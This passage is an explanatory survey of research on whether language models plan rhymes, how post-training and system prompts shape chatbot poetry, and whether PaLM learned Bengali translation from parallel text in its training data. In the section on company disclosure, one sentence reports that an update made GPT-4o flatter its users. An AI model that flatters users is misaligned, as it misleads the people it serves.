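Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) made this criticism in *What's the Plan?* and added that the evidence consisted of a few persuasive examples. They looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights.

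Hanna and Ameisen distinguish two parts of planning. In forward planning, the model's activity at an early token causes it to write a particular word or rhyme later. In backward planning, that activity also shapes the words in between, so that they lead to the planned ending. For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this may cause it to write "Austin" two tokens later. This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" before "Austin" whether or not it knew the answer. In Haiku's couplet, the "rabbit" features influenced both "rabbit" and the earlier word "like", which is evidence of forward and backward planning.

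Maar and colleagues used a simpler method than the replacement model. They chose ten families of rhymes, such as words that rhyme with "light", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They recorded a model's activity at the end of 85 of these lines and took the average, $\bar{h}$. To turn an "-ing" rhyme into an "-ight" rhyme, they added the following vector to the model's activity at a single token:

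$$v = 1.5\,(\bar{h}_{\text{ight}} - \bar{h}_{\text{ing}})$$

They tested each vector on the 20 remaining first lines, having the model write a second line 50 times for each. After a first line that ended in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced a correct rhyme without steering. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed badly to begin with.

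In most models, the steering worked only at the last word of the first line, which is weak evidence of planning. The vector makes the rest of the model process "wing" as if it rhymed with "light". A model that chose its rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line would also attend back to that word and produce the new rhyme.

A further test separates planning from improvisation more clearly. Maar and colleagues removed the last word from second lines that the models had written, then asked the same model to complete each line without seeing the first. Given "And stood for years, enduring every", for instance, a model might again write "trick", even though it could no longer see "brick", the word it had rhymed with. All the models chose words from the original rhyme family more often than chance. When a line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme family, the models completed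 it with a word from that family about as often as they completed ordinary lines with the original rhyme. The models had evidently chosen words in the middle of the line to lead to the rhyme, which is backward planning.

Part of this result may have another explanation. First lines that end in "night" or "light" probably differ in subject from those that end in "king" or "ring", so the steering vector may encode some of the subject as well as the sound. The word "night" is more likely to appear in a line about moonlight, whether or not the model planned a rhyme.

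The open models also seemed to plan a sound more than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models between the rhyming words "light" and "night", they changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may develop in larger models, which would fit the separate "rabbit" and "habit" features found in Haiku.

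### Weak backward planning in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen traced features in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. Their results on couplets were less favourable, but they found clear planning over very short distances. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-weight model correctly chose "an" more than 80 per cent of the time, and its features for "accountant" were already active before it wrote the article. When the researchers set such features to zero, the models did worse on words that need "an". When they multiplied the features by five where a model had failed, it did much better.

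The 32-billion-weight Qwen-3 model wrote the first lines of 985 couplets on 43 topics, and the smaller models completed them. The 14-billion-weight model produced an exact rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. It seemed to improvise more than Haiku did, beginning the second line with little sign of a plan. Towards the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, where the model picked up the sound to match.

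Interventions supported this account. Near the start of a line, Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the features that signal an approaching ending. Most models then rhymed more than two words early, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the researchers suppressed those features, the larger models rhymed less than 20 per cent of the time on couplets they had previously completed correctly.

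The researchers then steered the models by weakening the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthening those of a different rhyme. The models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which Hanna and Ameisen count as forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the original second line and from the one written under steering, and compared which rhyme the models produced after each. A line written to suit the new rhyme should make that rhyme easier to reach, but with steering still on, the models produced it equally often after either line. With steering off, they usually went back to the original rhyme, even after the line written under steering.

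The two studies disagree about backward planning, although both tested Qwen-3 models, and differences between their tests may account for much of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues hid the first line, so that only the words of the second line could suggest a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether those words had an extra effect while a known rhyme was also influencing the model. A slight bias towards the rhyme could show up in the first test and not in the second. The Qwen results contain signs of such a bias. Steering changed the middle of the line in the two larger models by more than random variation would, and the models seemed to use some features to plan short phrases. A feature for "night", for example, became active before "in the night". But when Hanna and Ameisen strengthened features of this kind in the openings of children's stories, only about 10 per cent of the 14-billion-weight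 model's continuations contained the word, made sense and had adapted the phrase before it.

### Rhyme information at the line break

Haiku's "rabbit" and "habit" features were active at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked whether open models also store the rhyme there. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word from a model's activity at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. Probes predicting eight tokens ahead did far better in couplets than in ordinary prose, where they did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

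Comparing these probes with others trained at the first token of the second line tests whether the line break holds something special. In Gemma 3, the line break's advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion weights to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen and Llama families, only the largest models had a clear advantage.

Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information. They ran a model on two versions of a first line, such as one ending in "a sudden sense of fright" and another in "a sudden sense of fear". At one token of the "fright" run, they replaced the model's activity with its activity from the "fear" run. If that token controlled the rhyme, the second line should rhyme with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows the percentage of the time this happened when they replaced the activity in every layer.

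| | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. In its early layers, the last word before the break controlled the rhyme, and around layer 30 control passed to the break itself. Five attention heads accounted for about 90 per cent of this transfer. The experiment used only five pairs of first lines, with 20 completions each, so the percentages are uncertain, but the small sample can't explain a difference as large as that between 67 and 2 per cent.

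In the other large models, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break, yet replacing that activity changed almost nothing. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar result with stories. A probe could often predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence, but transferring the activity from another prompt made the model introduce that prompt's animal less than 10 per cent of the time. Probes alone therefore can't establish that a model plans.

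Size doesn't explain why Gemma 3 27B differs from Llama 3.1 70B. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a strong effect in both Gemma 3 27B and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B. The tokenizers also differ, since Gemma's treats a comma and a line break as two tokens while the others merge them. That difference isn't enough on its own, because Gemma 3 12B also separates them and made no use of the line break. Storing the rhyme at the line break seems to be one of several ways to write a couplet, which Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 2 9B and Haiku happen to share.

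Ma and Rui say the other models rely on the rhyme word throughout the line, while Maar and colleagues call much the same behaviour planning, so this part of the disagreement is about the word "planning". Both sets of results show that these models take the rhyme sound from the last word of the first line. Showing whether they also prepare for the rhyme would require testing the words in between, which Ma and Rui did not do.

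### Small models and a clue from web pages

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tested two small base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with the same kind of features as the Haiku study. The paper first appeared as a replication of Anthropic's result. In Gemma, Jacopin suppressed the features for one rhyme and inserted a feature for a word with a different rhyme, trying each token of the prompt in turn. In one example, the prompt stopped just before the last word of the poem, where the model would normally rhyme with "about". Inserting the feature for "around" at the final token raised that word's probability to 0.457, while inserting it at any other token left the probability at about 0.00000005.

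A correction in July 2026 changed what this result means. The sensitive token in Haiku was the line break, several words before the rhyme, but in the small models it was the last token before the rhyme. Jacopin later found in experiments that the line break had no causal effect in the small models, which were choosing the rhyming word just before writing it.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026) reached the same conclusion with 444 test pairs and 8,640 complete lines. Inserting a feature at the line break almost always changed the next token, but the effect faded before the end of the line and never changed the rhyme. The paper suggests that the minimum model size for planning at the line break may lie between 2.6 billion weights and the size of Haiku. It also suggests that small models might hold a plan in a form these features do not capture. That would help reconcile its results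 with those of Maar and colleagues, who found some backward planning in models with as few as 1 billion weights.

Jacopin also reports that Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when the prompt was a single line of verse. It rhymed 78 per cent of the time when the prompt began with another couplet, and 81 per cent when the rhyme words were also enclosed in the HTML tags that make text bold on web pages. Jacopin calls this direct evidence that the model learned from poetry published on the web.

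Web poetry is a likely source, but the evidence is indirect. An increase of three percentage points is small, and bold tags appear on all kinds of web pages. The tags may just have drawn the model's attention to the words that had to rhyme. Stronger evidence would come from retraining the model without web poetry, or from estimating which training documents had made its rhymes more likely. The jump from 0 to 78 per cent suggests that the model, like Mistral 7B before its rhyming lesson, must already have been able to rhyme and needed a sign that a rhyme was due, but it doesn't show which sources the model learned from.

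### What a mechanism reveals about its origin

Knowing how a model produces a rhyme can rule out some accounts of where the rhyme came from. When researchers inserted "green", Haiku often wrote a new line that led to it. If Haiku had been reciting a memorised couplet, the insertion would probably have spoiled the line. Haiku also had no outside program checking the rhyme, unlike Deep-speare.

But the mechanism doesn't show when the model learned it. Pretraining, midtraining and post-training all adjust the same weights, and any of them could have produced the features at the line break. Haiku had already gone through post-training when Lindsey and colleagues examined it.

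Their study also describes features that Haiku apparently learned in post-training. These represent harmful requests in general and are active mainly in conversations between a user and an assistant. They draw on features for particular kinds of harm, which are active mainly in the sort of text used for pretraining. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku had combined the older concepts into a new one during fine-tuning. The "green" feature, by contrast, probably dates from pretraining, because it is active on the word "green" in many kinds of text. Haiku could still have learned later to use such features at the end of a line of verse.

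Base models provide better evidence. Maar and colleagues tested a base and a post-trained version of every model except Qwen3 32B, whose base version is not public. Steering at the line break worked in both the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The base models' second lines also led back to the right family of rhymes more often than chance. Next-token training can therefore produce both a signal at the line break that controls the rhyme and a tendency to write towards that rhyme, without any ratings or rewards.

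Post-training seems to strengthen these abilities. In the same experiments, the post-trained versions rhymed more often than the base versions and generally scored higher on the measures of planning. The improvement may depend on what post-training covers. Hanna and Ameisen compared base and post-trained Qwen-3 models on two short planning tasks. The base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", a choice that comes up constantly in ordinary text. The post-trained models, which had been trained with a focus on mathematics, were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" when the choice depended on a subtraction. Hanna and Ameisen did not make this comparison for couplets.

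Haiku probably also acquired at least the basis of its method in pretraining, but this is inferred from other companies' models. A base model's abilities may still depend partly on deliberate choices, as Olmo 3's mathematics scores did. If Gemma's developers had added extra verse to its training text, rhyme would be partly engineered, and the steering experiments would give the same results. The use of the line break to store the rhyme would still have emerged, much as the single sentiment unit did in 2017, because the next-token objective does not specify where a model should store a rhyme.

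The versions of Olmo saved during training would allow a more direct test. Researchers could steer each one to see when the end of the first line begins to control the rhyme, and whether that change coincides with a new mix of training text.

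## How companies shape the verse of their chat models

A chat model that answers a request for a poem with neat rhyming stanzas shows an ability to rhyme and a habit of rhyming unasked. Base models can also rhyme, so next-token training accounts for at least part of the ability. But most people use chat models, and companies shape the verse of those models after pretraining. They pay poets, reward some poems over others and, in at least one case, write instructions about rhyme.

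### Poets who write and grade training material

In May 2023 Scale AI, a San Francisco company that prepares training data, advertised for creative writers fluent in English, Japanese and Hindi. It offered $25 to $50 an hour and wanted people with master's degrees or doctorates, Quartz reported that September. Appen, an Australian competitor, was looking for someone to write and edit short stories, novels, screenplays and poems, according to The Star's *AI companies are hiring writers to improve the tech's language and creativity* (2023).

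The pay suggests that clients wanted literary skill. Rest of World's *Why Silicon Valley's biggest AI developers are hiring poets* (2023), which first reported these jobs, lists Scale AI's rate for ordinary data work in Japanese as $13.98 an hour, while expert poets, book editors and creative writers could earn up to $50. An Appen spokesperson said that such writers help the company make training data for "poetry, song lyrics, and narrative writing". So someone was choosing training material with verse in mind, which makes the result at least partly engineered. Outsiders can't tell which models were trained on this material. DailyAI's *Companies are hiring creative writers to train AI models* points out that the advertisements did not name the client. Scale AI and Appen have, however, worked for Meta, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft.

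Two years later Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models, advertised for a poet at $150 an hour. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, described the job in an October 2025 recording for the podcast Conversations with Tyler, *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. When an AI company wants its model to be better at poetry, Mercor finds poets to write examples of good responses and help measure the model's success, often with a rubric, a scoring guide like one a professor might use for an essay. A rubric could add points if a poem evokes a certain idea and subtract points for something the poet dislikes.

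Foody wants the graders to disagree a little, because graders who agree too much would miss unusual cases. The economist Tyler Cowen, who interviewed him, asked whose side he takes when ordinary readers prefer AI poems that people with more developed taste consider worse. Foody said it depends on the goal, and that researchers and product leaders at the AI companies decide. He would ideally have a grader whose work "gets a lot of traction from readers" rather than a poet with long academic training.

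Foody sells this service and did not name a model it had improved. His account is good evidence of how companies organise the work, but it doesn't show how much the work changes a model's poems.

### How poems and scores change the weights

A company can hire poets to write example answers for its model. Training raises the probability of each token in these poems, much as in pretraining, but each poem now follows a user's request, so the model learns what kind of poem to give when asked for one.

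A rubric works differently, because the model writes the poems itself. Suppose a rubric gives two points for a fresh image and one for keeping to the requested form, and subtracts two for a stock phrase. The model writes four poems, which score 3, 1, 1 and −1. The average is 1, so the best poem has an advantage of +2 and the worst −2. A program can't check a poem the way it checks a sum, but another language model can apply the rubric to thousands of poems, much as one scored open-ended chat for Olmo 3. Companies can also use a rubric only as a test, in which case it affects the model indirectly, through the changes researchers make to raise the score.

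Foody mentions a further method for tastes that a rubric can't capture: people repeatedly choose between two responses. Developers commonly turn such choices into scores with the formula

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(a)-R(b))}}$$

where $R$ is a poem's score. If raters choose the rhymed poem in 60 per cent of pairs, its score is about 0.41 higher than that of the unrhymed one. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The model that strikes the best balance gives poem $y$ the probability

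$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability before this training and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts out rhyming half its poems, and rhyme is the only thing that affects the score. With $\beta = 1$ it ends up rhyming 60 per cent of the time, which matches the raters. With $\beta = 0.1$ it rhymes 98 per cent of the time. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a nearly fixed habit, even if no one at the company decided that poems should rhyme. Real training only approximates this formula, and the calculation shows how a default could arise, not how ChatGPT's did.

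### ChatGPT's default style in 2024

The most detailed measurements of such a default come from Walsh, Preus and Gronski's *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024). They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 2,880 poems, covering 24 forms and styles and about 40 subjects, with three versions of the request. For comparison, they collected about 3,700 poems from the websites of the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets. They used a pronouncing dictionary to detect rhymes. The table gives percentages.

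| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems with at least one end rhyme | 90.2 | 89.5 | 65.0 |
| Average share of lines that rhyme | 63.9 | 65.2 | 29.5 |
| Stanzas with four lines (quatrains) | 66.8 | 59.6 | 16.7 |

The requests explain only part of the difference in quatrains. Of the 24 styles, only the ballad, the pantoum, common measure and the quatrain are normally built from quatrains throughout. When Walsh and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a limerick on social commentaries, which should have had five lines rhyming AABBA, it instead wrote five quatrains in rhyming couplets.

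The vocabulary was just as uniform. Three quarters of GPT-4's poems contained "echo" or "whisper", and 87 per cent of GPT-3.5's contained at least one of "embrace", "grace", "dance" and "dreams". In a smaller sample that the researchers marked by hand, almost 74 per cent of GPT-3.5's poems were mainly iambic, compared with about 53 per cent of GPT-4's. Walsh and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had the same default but was better at dropping it when a form such as haiku required something else.

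The human poems came from two websites that favour prestigious, canonical work, and Walsh and colleagues note that the models may have trained on more popular verse. Greeting cards, hymns and song lyrics rhyme far more than poems in modern literary magazines do, so the models might have learned from ordinary web text that a poem usually rhymes. The study tested only chat versions of the models, so it can't separate that explanation from an effect of post-training.

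These figures describe models that are several generations old. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI said that its new model was more reliable at sustaining unrhymed iambic pentameter and free verse. It gave no measurements of the improvement, but the announcement shows that OpenAI considered unrhymed verse worth improving.

### Why GPT-4 would not stop rhyming

GPT-3's critics had doubted that it could ever rhyme fluently, but users of GPT-4 soon had trouble getting it to stop rhyming. Two days after the model's release, Ladish (2023) reported on Twitter that telling it not to rhyme didn't work for long, and that it gave bizarre justifications when asked to show its work. The one method that worked was to ask for a list of words that do not rhyme, and then for a poem with those words at the ends of its lines. Someone else suggested asking for "free verse".

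Both workarounds suggest that GPT-4 could write unrhymed lines and that the request for a poem triggered the rhyming. One person replying to Ladish wondered whether OpenAI had rewarded rhyme heavily in post-training to make up for the tokenizer's effects. Another thought it simpler to suppose that most poems in the training text rhyme and that the model had no consistent idea of what it was doing.

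All of this was conjecture. The success of "free verse" fits the explanation from training text, because unrhymed poems often appear on pages that use that label. It would also fit a reward for rhyme, if raters had mostly judged answers to plain requests for a poem. Choosing between the two explanations requires comparing the same model before and after post-training, but GPT-4's base version is not public.

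### Llama 3.1 before and after post-training

West and Potts (2025) made such a comparison for another model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. They compared the base model with Meta's own post-trained version and with one made with Tulu 3, a published post-training recipe that combines example answers, preference pairs and reinforcement learning.

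Each version wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each subject, the researchers entered five poems per version in three contests. People compared pairs of poems, choosing the more original in one contest, the more pleasant in another and the one they preferred in the third. They made 720 comparisons in all. For each criterion, the table shows how many of the four contests each version won.

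| | Most original | Most pleasant | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's post-training | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Readers' preferences correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). A company that trains a model on ordinary readers' choices should therefore expect more pleasant poems, but not more original ones. Cowen raised this trade-off with Foody. The test covered only four subjects and 60 poems, but all three versions started from the same weights, so the differences between them come from post-training.

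West and Potts print three example poems about coffee. Both post-trained models rhyme in couplets ("air" with "care", "friend" with "end"), while the only rhyme in the base model's poem is "insane" with "brain". West and Potts did not count rhymes, and three selected poems are too few to show that post-trained models rhyme by default.

Their test with random numbers better shows how a default might form. They asked each model 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base model chose 7 somewhat more often than any other number, while Meta's post-trained version chose it most of the time, so post-training had greatly strengthened an existing preference. Rhyme could have become a default in the same way, with models learning from web text a mild expectation that poems rhyme and raters' choices turning it into a rule.

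The evidence therefore connects post-training most directly with how readers rate a poem. Post-training plausibly also contributes to rhyming by default, but that is still an inference. Base models can rhyme, so the ability doesn't depend on post-training. Maar and colleagues found that post-trained models completed couplets with a rhyme more often, which could reflect greater skill, a stronger habit, or both.

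The writer Gwern Branwen is more certain. In comments on an essay by the scholar Hollis Robbins, Branwen blames chatbot tuning for years of bad AI verse, with its lazy ABAB and AABB rhyme schemes and its echoes and whispers. The description matches what Walsh and colleagues counted, but Branwen offers no controlled comparison. Branwen also says that good base models are no longer available, and doubts that anyone could make one like GPT-3 now that chatbot text is so common.

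*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) raises the same difficulty about Llama's base models, whose training text may include the output of other language models. If Llama's base version was trained on many ChatGPT poems, the comparison would understate how much post-training changes verse. The origin of a habit would also be harder to trace, because a habit that one company created in post-training could pass to another company's model through next-token training.

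### Instructions about verse in Claude's system prompts

Companies can also change a model's poems without changing its weights. In *System Prompts*, Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. In the one for Claude Sonnet 3.7, dated 24 February 2025, the company tells Claude to avoid "hackneyed imagery or metaphors or predictable rhyming schemes" in poetry. Anthropic would hardly have written this unless the model tended towards such verse by default, and the instruction could only help if the model could write something else.

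The published prompts do not apply when developers use Claude through Anthropic's API. In 2025 a researcher could therefore have requested the same poems from the same weights, with and without the instruction, and measured what it changed.

Anthropic left the line out of the prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. Breunig (2025) calls such instructions hot-fixes, temporary repairs that a company can drop once it has trained the next model to behave differently. As evidence, he reports that Claude 4 could count the letters in "strawberry" without the old instruction about counting. He reports no similar test for poems, and Anthropic has not confirmed his explanation. The company may have trained the new models to write verse differently, or it may have decided that the line wasn't needed.

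A more recent prompt, dated 1 September 2026 in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), forbids Claude from reproducing poems or song lyrics, except those first published before 1929. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) connects the rule with a lawsuit by two music publishers over training on lyrics. The rule does not cover how Claude should write its own poems.

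### What companies do not disclose

Willison also found that Anthropic leaves parts of the system prompt unpublished, including the blocks it adds for particular tools. Much less is public about training. The job advertisements and Foody's interview do not reveal how many poems a given model trained on, what the rubrics rewarded, or whether raters favoured rhyme.

Without those details, an outsider can't tell a default that a company wanted from a side effect. Side effects do happen. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it acknowledges "unintentionally" made the model flatter its users. If ChatGPT rhymes by default because raters generally liked pleasant poems, that default came from post-training but was not engineered, because nobody aimed for it.

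Researchers could test this with Olmo 3, whose versions and training material are published. They could ask every version for the same few hundred poems, count how many rhyme, and search the example answers and preference pairs for verse. If the share of rhymed poems jumped after one stage, they could remove the verse from that stage's material and train again. That would show whether the habit of rhyming came from that verse or from a broader preference for pleasant answers.

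## Translation and the claim that Google's AI taught itself Bengali

Researchers have studied translation by removing text and retraining models in this way, and the results are relevant to the well-known claim that Google's AI taught itself Bengali.

### The 60 Minutes broadcast and Mitchell's reply

In an April 2023 report on Google's AI for the CBS programme 60 Minutes, the presenter Scott Pelley said that some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". His example was a Google program that had adapted on its own to prompts in "the language of Bangladesh, which it was not trained to know". According to the transcript in CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, these words were part of the programme's narration and were not spoken by a Google executive. But James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, said immediately afterwards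 that with very little prompting in Bengali "it can now translate all of Bengali".

The program was PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied on Twitter that Google had trained PaLM on Bengali, and pointed to the company's paper about the model. In the paper, Bengali makes up 0.026 per cent of the training data, according to BuzzFeed News, or roughly 194 million tokens, according to The Daily Beast's *60 Minutes Made a Shockingly Wrong Claim About Google's AI Chatbot Bard*. That is a tiny share of the data but still a large amount of Bengali text. The two figures agree if the percentage excludes computer code, which made up 5 per cent of PaLM's 780 billion tokens.

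Mitchell argued that a model trained on Bengali will easily "slide into what it knows of Bengali" when prompted in Bengali. She added that no AI can produce well-formed sentences in a language it has never had access to.

A Google spokesperson, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said PaLM had been trained to complete sentences in many languages, but not to translate or answer questions, and had "learned these emergent capabilities on its own".

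Post's claim is more defensible than the broadcast's, which was wrong that PaLM had no training in Bengali. A model could process a great deal of Bengali and English without learning which sentences mean the same thing, so it would be surprising if PaLM had learned to translate from two unconnected collections of text. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had described PaLM as learning this way when he demonstrated it in 2022. "PaLM has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English," he said. Parallel text is the same content in two languages, placed together.

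### A search for translations in PaLM's training text

Pichai's statement was almost certainly false. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for translations between English and 44 other languages in the text that Google had used to train PaLM. Two of the three worked at Google and so had access to it. They proceeded as follows:

1. A program labelled each token with a language. A passage, meaning a document or a piece of one up to 2,048 tokens long, counted as bilingual if it had an unbroken run of at least ten English tokens and a run of at least five in another language.
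2. The researchers split the bilingual passages into sentences and used a separate model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. This model gives similar lists to sentences that mean the same thing in different languages.
3. For every sentence in the passage's less common language, they found the closest sentence in the other language. They kept the pair if the two lists, $u$ and $v$, were near enough to each other by the measure below, which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction. The limit was 0.6.

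$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

4. Further filters discarded pairs that differed greatly in length or were nearly identical.

About 1.4 per cent of the passages were bilingual, and 0.34 per cent contained at least one translated sentence. Briakou and colleagues report more than 30 million translation pairs, although their counts by language add up to about 28 million. For Bengali they found 16,138 passages with translations, containing 43,046 sentence pairs.

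Some of these pairs will be mistakes. The researchers read 100 of the English–French passages and found five wrongly labelled, but they expect their tools to do worse on languages with less text. Even if nine in ten of the Bengali pairs were false matches, PaLM's training data would have contained more than 4,000 Bengali sentences with their English translations.

Only 20 of the 100 English–French passages contained straightforward translations, such as a mathematics abstract printed first in English and then in French. Another 20 had related content in the two languages. In one, forum users discussed how to say "Sorry, I have been very disorganized" in French. The rest included conversations that mixed languages, foreign titles in bibliographies, and unrelated text on the same page.

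The French pairs were good enough to train a dedicated translation system. A system trained on 3.3 million of them scored within a point of one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard research collection. The training text also contained the format researchers use to request a translation. The label "French:" introduced a translated sentence 415 times, but "Bengali:" did so only twice.

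### Why predicting the next token rewards translation

Post was right that PaLM had no separate translation objective, but next-token training on a page with translations is much like translation training. When a Bengali translation follows an English sentence, the loss on the translation depends on how well the model predicts each Bengali token from the English sentence and the Bengali tokens before it. Developers commonly train dedicated translation systems to reduce this same loss, but they train them only on translations, whereas a language model encounters such passages only occasionally.

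The English sentence makes the Bengali one much easier to predict. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for English and French in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, using models with 1.3 billion weights. They gave each model a passage to predict, along with either the matching sentences in the other language or unrelated ones of the same length. In a model trained in the ordinary way, the matching sentences lowered the loss by 0.72 to 0.87 nats per token more than the unrelated ones did. A reduction of 0.8 nats makes each correct token about 2.2 times as probable. Over a 25-token sentence, that adds up to 20 nats, about five times the reduction from knowing the rhyme in the earlier example with "night".

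### How well PaLM translated Bengali

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it, according to AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots*. The broadcast did not explain either point, but a test that came with the search of PaLM's training text partly answers her. Bender also objected that talk of emergence shields companies from accountability.

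The usual measure of translation quality is BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its words and short word sequences also appear in a human translation of the same text. Briakou and colleagues tested PaLM on 1,012 sentences from Wikipedia. With no examples in the prompt, it scored 30.8 from Bengali into English, compared with 44.9 from French. Adding five example translations raised the scores to 35.4 and 47.2. PaLM could translate a good deal of Bengali, but less accurately than French. A test on encyclopaedia sentences can't establish that it could translate all of the language.

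In the other direction, the researchers used chrF, a similar measure that compares sequences of characters. PaLM scored 27.8 from English into Bengali when the prompt used the English label "Bengali:", largely because a third of its answers were not in Bengali. When the label was the language's own name, written in Bengali, the score rose to 43.5 and nearly every answer was in Bengali. Five examples in the prompt raised the score to 47.2.

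Changing the label thus produced about four fifths of the gain from five examples, although a label contains no information about how to translate a sentence. Prompting here mostly got PaLM to write in the right language. This fits Mitchell's account much better than the idea that PaLM picked up Bengali from a few prompts.

### Retraining without the translations

PaLM's training text contained translations, but that doesn't prove PaLM learned from them. Comparing how well it translated different languages doesn't prove it either, because languages with more text also had more translations (the correlation was 0.94). PaLM might have translated French better than Bengali simply because it had more French text to learn from.

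Briakou and colleagues therefore trained smaller versions of PaLM from scratch on different selections of its text, keeping the total amount the same. They first replaced the passages containing translations, which made up 0.5 per cent of the training examples, with other bilingual passages. They then replaced all bilingual text with passages each written in a single language other than English, and finally used only English text. The table gives average BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt.

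| | All text | No translations | No bilingual text | English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 12.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 8 billion weights | 24.0 | 22.2 | 22.4 | 17.3 |

Removing the translations, which made up half a per cent of the training text, lowered the smaller model's score by 7.4 points, well over half its total. Removing the remaining bilingual text, about twice as much text, lowered it by another 1.2 points. Translations helped this model far more than an equal amount of other bilingual text.

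The larger model depended much less on translations, losing 1.8 points without them, or 3.0 when the prompt included five examples. Even the version trained only on text tagged as English scored 17.3. Tagging errors had left some text from other languages in that data, and Briakou and colleagues suggest that a larger model makes better use of it. They also found that this remaining ability was confined to languages written in the Latin alphabet, where related words often look alike, as "nation" does in English and French.

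Bengali has its own script and few such resemblances to English, so it should be harder to translate without examples. The experiment can't confirm this, because the one-billion-weight model scored below 1 on Bengali even when trained on all the text. It also doesn't show how much the full PaLM, with 540 billion weights, relied on translations. The drop from 7.4 points to 1.8 suggests that very large models might need translations less, but two model sizes are too few to extrapolate from.

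### The January 2026 experiment

A later experiment separated the kinds of bilingual text more cleanly. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with 1.35 billion weights each. Each model learned from English and either French, German or Spanish, with 60 billion tokens available per language.

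To find bilingual documents, the researchers estimated the share $p$ of each document that was in English and calculated its entropy, a measure of how mixed it was:

$$H = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

This measure is 0 for a document in one language. With natural logarithms, it passes the researchers' threshold of 0.1 when about 2 per cent of the text is in a second language. A large language model then checked the candidates and sorted them into three groups. Parallel documents, such as theses with abstracts in two languages, dictionary pages and Airbnb listings, made up 14 per cent. Another 72 per cent mixed languages without translating, as when an English article quotes a French song. In the last 14 per cent, the passages in different languages were unrelated. Bilingual documents made up about 2 per cent of all the text, so the parallel ones made up about 0.3 per cent.

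For each language pair, Shao and colleagues trained four models: one on all the documents, one without any bilingual documents, one with only the parallel documents put back, and one with only the mixed documents put back. Each prompt included five examples. The question-answering test pairs a text in one language with a question in another, and the table shows the average of the German and Spanish results.

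| | All text | No bilingual documents | Parallel put back | Mixed put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average BLEU | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |
| Answers in German when asked for German (%) | 86.6 | 43.6 | 89.7 | 45.2 |
| Correct answers across languages (%) | 30.4 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 29.5 |

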